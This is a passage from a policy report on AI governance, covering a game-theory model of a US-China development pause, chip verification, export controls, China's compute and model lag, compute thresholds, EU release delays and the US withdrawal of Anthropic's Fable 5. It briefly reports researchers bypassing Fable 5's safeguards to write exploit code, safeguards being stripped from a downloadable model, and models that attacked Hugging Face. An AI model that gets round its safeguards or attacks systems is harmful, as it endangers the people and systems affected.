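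An inspector who looked only at the visible gap would see no change. Inspectors would also have to detect violations sooner as the pause went on, because a ten-month delay in detection that is short enough at the start would be too long a year into the pause.

The date moves a lot with the inputs. In each row below, one feature of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
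|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting after a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

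Matched safety research weakens the temptation to cheat by making the pause safer and so more valuable. Gan's 36-month pause effectively ends at month 31.8, because by then a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

None of these dates is a forecast for a treaty. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent are much lower than those in his own simulation. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than join a race with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Its threat to restart therefore becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries gain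 so little from cooperating that the agreement ends by month 0.1.

Gan also treats a country as beaten once its rival passes the level at which the country paused. But in his model, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheated from the first day. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example as a military advantage.

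The result that compute growth shortens the window is sturdier than any of the dates, but it assumes that a cheat can secretly use its whole stock of chips, including new ones. Chip inspections are meant to prevent exactly that. Gan's formula for catch-up time with constant research speed shows how much this could matter:

$$T^*=\frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (10.6 percent), and *u* is the ratio of the follower's diffusion to its own research, about 4.4 at the start. The formula gives a catch-up time of 16 months, longer than Gan's 12 because it leaves out growth. A follower limited to a hidden one percent of its chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed. That would raise *u* to 44 and the catch-up time to about three years. If inspectors also kept new chips out of the hidden stock, the catch-up time would not shrink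 much as the pause went on. This rough calculation suggests that control over new chips matters more to the length of a pause than the size of the lead does.

### Why near-equal rivals have less time

A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches a leader that has paused, because less is left to copy, while one that relies on its own research keeps its pace and speeds up as it gets more chips. If the second kind of follower had the leader's compute and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in Gan's example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

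If the two countries are equally advanced, one that cheats by making a secret advance takes the lead at once. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to win, but never starts if it needs only a six-month lead.

AI Futures expects China to want a deal because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this, arguing that China is only about eight months behind in AI, leads in robots, batteries and electricity, and may see no reason to accept such an invasive treaty. A co-author of the scenario replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Both may be right, in which case a narrowing gap would make the United States more willing to sign an agreement but would also make the agreement harder to keep. AI Futures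 itself gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### What inspectors can check

Chips are the easiest thing to verify. Officials can count new chips as they leave the few factories that make them and trace older ones through sales records. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need as much electricity as a city. AI Futures estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It also estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence, if China started diverting it a year before the deal. This second estimate is from a supplement quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. Both estimates come from the group that designed Plan A, whose members disagreed about hidden projects while they wrote it.

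Even if inspectors knew where a chip was, they would need monitoring equipment inside the data centre to tell whether it was being used for a training run or for serving customers. Astral Codex Ten reports that this equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimated cost of less than ten billion dollars for the first equipment and 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle than access. Gan includes only resources in his monitoring cost and leaves out the security risk of letting a rival see into one's most important facilities.

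Algorithms are much harder to control, because they can exist in a researcher's head or a short file. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given system by 60 percent a year. A system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,000 after five years and about ten after a decade. A pause on research would slow that decline, but inspectors would still have to look for ever smaller runs. Below some size, they can't tell a dangerous experiment from a harmless one. A commenter on AI Futures' announcement therefore argued that limits on data centres cannot prevent extinction unless governments also restrict what researchers publish.

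Plan A does nearly the opposite and requires companies to publish all their AI research, so that outsiders can spot a dangerous method and governments can agree to ban it. Hidden projects could read the same research. Secrecy carries a similar risk, because officials from both countries would still know about any very efficient method, and either government could use it without telling the other. AI Futures is betting that a published method is of little use without many chips. One reader of the scenario supports this by claiming that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but the bet would fail if even one discovery worked on small machines.

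### When one side suspects the other

Plan A's ultimate penalty for a breakdown is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the other country could quickly seize them. Each country would destroy its own chips rather than lose them, which would also remove the overhang. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that the planned build-up of data centres is a good idea only if this threat is reliable.

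*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives two reasons to doubt it. A country whose economy depended less on AI might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators consider it too dangerous, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree to ban the method. The author replied that muddling through case by case would still be better than the present situation, and invited readers to propose something better.

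The critique's best point is that a forbidden AI project would probably be harder to prove than a missile launch. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows when missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see them. Such a project would more likely come to light through a disputed reading of chip records or an argument between experts about what an experiment was for. Gan's game omits this difficulty by assuming that every violation inspectors report is real and that both governments believe the report.

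## What chip export controls and compute limits have done

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's compute unilaterally, whereas a treaty would limit compute in both countries and send inspectors to check. These controls have produced more data than any other policy instrument. Analysts can estimate how many chips China has and how far its models trail American ones, but it is much harder to estimate how much of that gap the controls caused.

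### Four years of rules

The October 2022 rules required a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia, the dominant AI chip designer, could still sell China versions that computed just as fast but had slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, closed this gap. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS began to measure computing power relative to a chip's size, and it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale.

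The US then tried to limit chip exports worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access, set national caps for dozens of other countries, and denied access to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Trump administration never enforced it.

In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls by allowing sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best at the time. Officials had worried that a complete ban was speeding up Chinese chip development, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25 percent tariff, testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the number sold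 to American customers. Beijing then restricted imports to protect demand for domestic chips, which limited sales more than the American conditions did. About 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

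Chinese companies could also rent chips that they couldn't buy. BIS had advised that selling computing power was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under an interim rule of November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, in any data centre in the world. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule came too late to have affected the Chinese models of 2026.

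### How much compute China has

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, counting legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access.

China gets much of its compute through gaps in the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, thinks that American cloud companies could be adding over 60 percent to China's compute, which would make rented chips more than a third of the total.

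Smuggling estimates vary even more. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combined evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, as in the US indictment of Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, with evidence of the volume that brokers sell inside China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives 290,000 as the low end of the resulting range. It also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

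China's own factories supply little AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. IFP's estimate for 2026, cited by the Hudson Institute, is 1 to 2 percent of American output. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but manufacturing problems leave only a fifth of its output usable.

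### How far Chinese models trail

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and infers each model's ability from the tasks it solves. The table below draws on its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) released in May, and on CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute covers only hacking skills, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

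| Evaluator | Chinese model | Skills tested | American model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023–2025 | General | Various | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
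| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI found that open-weight models (which anyone can download) lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025. That gap has since narrowed.

Claims that China has caught up mostly rely on other tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looks only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them use tasks that are not public. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores, 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one, on a leaderboard where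 users vote for the answer they prefer. A percentage gap means little on such a scale. If it works like a chess rating, users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time, but that does not measure the hardest tasks each model can do.

How Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. It beat the best American models at building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32 percent on a test of writing software exploits, while the leading American models scored 76 percent.

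The lag in months also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 trail closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, based on how long ago a closed model reached the same score. It also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, open-weight models would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points and reach today's best score.

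### Why the lag doesn't measure the controls

Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot be used to compare the lag before and after them. Several things besides the controls could also produce a lag of six or seven months.

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation for China's lag behind the United States. Heffernan puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. A country that invests far less would own fewer chips even under free trade. The controls may also discourage investment, since companies have less reason to raise money for chips they can't buy. Free access to chips doesn't guarantee success. The French company Mistral faces no such controls, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3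 of DeepSeek's R1, released that January. This is only weak evidence, because Medium 3 was a mid-sized model.

Talent is probably an advantage for China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there.

Copying shrinks the lag, notably through distillation (training models on the outputs of American ones). Heffernan reports an IFP analysis in which 16 times the compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and distillation would cut that lead by about half. This would match the observed lag of 6.5 months, but the account is second-hand, and a model with one adjustable factor can easily fit one number.

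Kimi K3's uneven scores may be a better clue. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about exploits. That would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly on cyber ones. But GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern in CAISI's results, with a shorter lag on cyber tasks than overall. Either Z.ai's model learned to hack in some other way, or the explanation applies only to some companies.

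The case that the controls widened the gap rests on the difference in compute and on what Chinese companies say. Tencent's president admitted in November 2026 that training would slow and updates would be late, and Alibaba's chief executive expects his company's shortage of compute to get worse. These statements are believable because companies have reason to avoid telling investors such things. But US policy isn't the only cause of the shortage. The Chinese government could at any time let in the 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same rated computing power as an H100, so these chips equal about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's compute.

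The opposing argument is that scarcity made Chinese companies efficient and gave Huawei a protected market. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its breakthrough model of January 2025 for $6 million, and Brookings attributes China's focus on efficient models partly to limited compute and capital. The argument about Huawei looks weak for now. Demand for its products has risen, but its output is tiny and may fall further behind, partly because the controls also cover chipmaking machines. The argument about efficiency is stronger, though a poorly funded company would economise even without the controls. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods, so American laboratories can use them. Efficiency gains shared this way would leave China's lag unchanged and bring forward advanced AI for everyone.

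The November 2026 rule should help separate these explanations. If a lack of compute is holding China back, the lag should grow in 2027, mostly at smaller companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which don't have stockpiles like those of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. If scarcity mainly stimulates Chinese industry, any increase in the lag should be brief, and Huawei's output should rise relative to Nvidia's. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could widen from six or seven months to nine. But American companies are cracking down on distillation at the same time, so a wider lag by itself would not show which of the two measures had worked.

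### How much less compute slows progress

To predict the effect of a limit on chips, one needs the elasticity of research output to compute: the percentage by which research slows when compute falls by one percent. If this elasticity, ε, is constant, halving compute multiplies the pace of progress by

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

| Elasticity (ε) | Pace with half the compute | Time to make 12 months' progress |
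|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 13.8 months |
| 0.5 | 71% | 17.0 months |
| 0.9 | 54% | 22.4 months |

Gan assumes 0.5 in his simulations. Nobody has measured the true value, and the closest attempts disagree.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers. In their basic estimate, the elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, which means companies can replace one with the other quite easily. In a second estimate, which accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as the best models do, the elasticity is close to zero, which means extra researchers can hardly make up for missing chips.

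The two versions have very different implications for a chip limit. Let *K* be compute, *L* research labour and σ the elasticity of substitution, and suppose that the two inputs start out equally important. A standard formula for research output is then

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho}+\tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

If a company loses half its compute, its output falls to 73 percent of the original level when σ is 2.6 and to 50 percent when σ is near zero. If it also doubles its research staff, output rises to 115 percent when σ is 2.6 but stays at 50 percent when σ is near zero. This difference matters more as AI systems take over research labour, because AI labour is easy to multiply. But AI labour also runs on chips, so a strict enough limit would restrict both inputs.

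*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the main innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from methods that help more at larger scale, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer with little compute would therefore have gained far less from the same ideas. This suggests that a limit on compute also slows progress in algorithms, which points to a high elasticity. However, the data end in 2023, just before companies learned to train models to reason at length.

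The IFP figures allow a rough estimate for China. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so a 13-month lead comes to a little over three months per doubling. If the new rules removed all remote access and all smuggled chips, China would lose up to 45 percent of its compute, which would add about 2.8 months to its lag. If distillation still offset half of that, the lag would grow by 1.4 months, from 6.5 to about eight. If American companies also prevented all distillation of their models, the lag would be about 16 months. On these numbers, stopping distillation would add more to the lag than cutting off the chips, and smuggled chips already in China will keep working regardless of US policy.

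### Compute thresholds at home

Domestic laws mostly use compute thresholds to impose extra duties on developers, who may still train models above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York use 10²⁶. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can predict the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

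Training compute is already a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and DeepSeek's R1 about 4 × 10²⁴. R1 scores 14 index points higher, yet only GPT-4 is above the European threshold. Epoch AI's more speculative estimates put GPT-5 below the American threshold when it came out in August 2025, and Grok 4, a slightly weaker model, at five times that threshold.

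One reason is algorithmic progress. A 22,000-fold gain in 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about small models, the gain that doesn't depend on scale is at most 1.5-fold a year, and the same tenfold reduction would take at least five and a half years. A law aimed at dangerous capabilities must therefore keep lowering its threshold, while a law aimed only at the leading companies must keep raising it because their training runs keep growing, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

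Inference-time computing also weakens training thresholds, which don't count it. Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, so users can get better results by using more compute on each question. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason. Part of that difference comes from additional training, which most thresholds do count, so the full eight points overstate how much progress the thresholds miss.

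Distillation also gets around a compute threshold, because a model that learns from a stronger one gains abilities without repeating the training that produced them. A limit on a country's total stock of chips would at least cover inference, but it would not stop distillation either.

### Who is slowed, and what happens to the risk

Export controls probably do little to delay the first development of a given capability anywhere in the world, because American companies usually develop new capabilities first. The controls may even bring that date forward, because chip factories can't meet demand and a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to China can go to an American laboratory instead. The controls can delay when China develops the capability, and the evidence is compatible with anything from almost no delay to several months.

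Whether this lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on how careful the follower is and what the leader does with its advantage. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a close race would erode safety standards, and noted that only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations (The Decoder, 2026). Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but CAISI also found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. These findings are about misuse and provide little evidence about loss of control. The models that attacked Hugging Face were American.

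The race models' case for export controls also assumes that the leader will use a larger lead to be more cautious. Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, which is an argument for extending the lead first. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington who made this argument how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She read the policies as implying that a larger lead is always better. If policymakers take that view, the leader would never use the time gained from the controls for safety.

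A domestic limit on compute slows the leader instead, and in the race models this can backfire. Combining it with export controls would protect more of the lead, provided that Chinese companies remain dependent on foreign chips. The longer the controls last, the more reason those companies have to end that dependence.

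## What binding rules have done to release dates and safety

Laws governing developers' behavior have a shorter record than export controls. Their clearest effect so far has been to delay the release of some products in Europe. There is much less evidence that any law has slowed the training of a leading model, and nobody has measured how any of these laws affects the probability of catastrophe.

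### Late releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report by the research institute GovAI, has the best count of delayed and withheld releases, though it has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so the report's total of 68 cases seems to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets.

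GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute. It had to judge motives from public sources, and a company that wants a weaker law has a reason to blame it. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believe companies hold products back to make a political point.

Data protection law caused most of the delays, especially through its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data. The UK has broadly the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to milder enforcement and quicker guidance. If that is right, regulators can reduce delays without a change in the law.

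Some individual delays were long. The table combines GovAI's figures with reports from Euronews (2025), TechRepublic (*EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*) and The Next Web (*For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

| Product | Arrival in the EU, compared with the US |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, web version | 71 days later |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | More than two months later |
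| Google's AI Overviews | Nine months later, in eight member states |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months later |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Withheld at launch |
| Apple's Siri AI | Withheld in June 2026, with no date |

Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that would make it open the same features to rival assistants.

News reports focus on the worst cases. In GovAI's data, the EU had to wait for the top-ranked model of the time only once. That model was Claude 3 Opus, and European developers could build on it from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, no company delayed a public release in either market.

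These delays are not evidence that development slowed, because the companies had already trained the models. Lost European revenue might slow the next model slightly, but GovAI did not study that. The delays also do little to protect Europeans from catastrophe, because a system that escaped from an American data centre would endanger them even if it had not been released in Europe.

### What the AI statutes require

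The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. For models that the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk, they must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw the model from the EU market and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

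Separate duties cover "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. Companies were due to meet the first of these in August 2026. eTrade for all explains that the bodies writing the technical standards missed their 2025 deadline, which left companies without an agreed way to show compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The first deadline was therefore postponed by 16 months, nearly as long as the longest product delay in the table.

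California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American statute. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a compute threshold. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

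*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that among American AI bills up to June 2026, the strictest failed and the modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Laws of that kind should have almost no effect on release dates. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer wait for permission to train a model, and a company that already writes safety reports loses little time by filing them.

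### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The United States has no federal licensing law for AI models, yet in June 2026 its government held back the newest models of two companies. This began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order says that the section on this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing.

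Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders of computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 Anthropic received an order to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would shut off both models for every customer. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

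On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The department lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The order cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few listed countries but applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated using a model as receiving its technology, although users see only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that training produces). The department might reply that access allows distillation, which means training another model on those answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but the department withdrew the order a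 week later.

The withdrawal clearly delayed deployment. Its effect on development was probably small, though not zero, because for two weeks Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best model. METR's estimates for October, a doubled pace with AI explaining around 80 percent of the speed-up, allow a rough ceiling on the loss. Without any AI help, the pace would have been 1.2 times the earlier one:

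$$14\ \text{days}\times\left(1-\frac{1.2}{2}\right)\approx 6\ \text{days}$$

The true loss must have been smaller, since American employees were not covered and all staff kept Anthropic's older models. This does not count the time engineers spent on new safeguards instead of their usual work.

The safety gain also looks small. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. This account comes from a company defending its product, but the government has not published a technical case against it, and the order gave no details.

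The episode may have had effects beyond the change to one filter. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, staff and compute for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. It was already cooperating before June, so the order does not fully explain these commitments. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that this should not become the long-term default. The public had to wait until July 9, when the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests that laboratories comply because resisting would probably harm them more. After June 12, they had an example of the possible consequences.

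The government completed the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the arrangement de facto licensing. This kind of review delays releases but does not restrict training, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such rules can undermine mutual restraint.

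### What data protection did to apps and investment

Since AI law is too new for good statistics, the best evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes from other fields. One is data privacy, where the EU began to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. In the paper's model of the long-run effect, GDPR reduces both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. The loss is this large because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches also removes many apps that would have succeeded.

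The study has no clean comparison group because the GDPR covers any app with European users. It relies mainly on the change over time, and Google's tightening of its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018 could explain part of the fall. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy people gained, which was the purpose of the law.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared the change in venture investment in EU companies after May 2018 with the change in the United States over the same period. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent.

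But a boom in American investment would produce the same result as a slump in Europe. And if investors moved a million dollars from Europe to America, the gap would widen by two million, though total investment would be unchanged. The study also covers only the first months, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply the law. It is good evidence that a regional rule can make that region fall behind, but much weaker evidence that such a rule slows a technology worldwide.

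The comparison fails for a catastrophe because these studies measure averages over thousands of companies, while the danger from AI may come mostly from one. If a law drove a third of AI developers out of business but left the most reckless one running, the studies' methods would show a large effect, but the risk of catastrophe might hardly change. Privacy violations also happen often enough for regulators to learn from them and adjust the rules, which they cannot do with an event that happens once.

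### Speed against safety in drug review

Medicines are a rare case in which researchers weighed timing and safety in the same unit. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies began paying fees so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Reviews became much faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues asked whether patients gained more from earlier drugs than they lost from unsafe ones.

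They estimated that faster review was worth $14 to $31 billion to patients and companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their extreme upper bound for this loss was 56,000 years of life, two-fifths of the lowest estimate of the gain.

The life-year comparison is uncertain because the gains are economic values divided by $100,000 per year of life, not counts of patients who survived. At $250,000 per year, the lowest gain would fall to 56,000 life-years. The upper bound on harm also omits drugs that caused injuries but stayed on sale. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later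 or to need serious warnings. FDA staff disputed the paper's data. If the finding is right, a deadline can cause rushed decisions even when faster review is worthwhile overall.

Regulators can count the harm from bad drugs because there are many drugs and a bad one can be withdrawn, but they can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe this way. Although none of GovAI's 375 releases caused an existential catastrophe, that record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to 0.8 percent per release (three divided by 375). That upper bound is far too high to be reassuring, and it applies to future models only if they are no more dangerous than past ones.

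If eight billion people have about 40 years left each, extinction caused by AI would take away 320 billion years of life, not counting people not yet born. Raising its probability by one in a million would therefore lose 320,000 years on average, slightly more than Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the years of life gained from faster drug review. A regulator would have to detect changes in risk of around one in a million to weigh a gain of that size against the danger. Moving quickly could still be worthwhile, because AI's benefits could also be far larger than those of faster drug review. A drug can harm only those who take it, but an AI system can do damage during testing, before any regulator decides whether to approve its release.

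### Have the rules changed developers' conduct?

A law might reduce risk by changing what companies do long before anyone could see its effect on catastrophes, but there is little evidence even of such changes.

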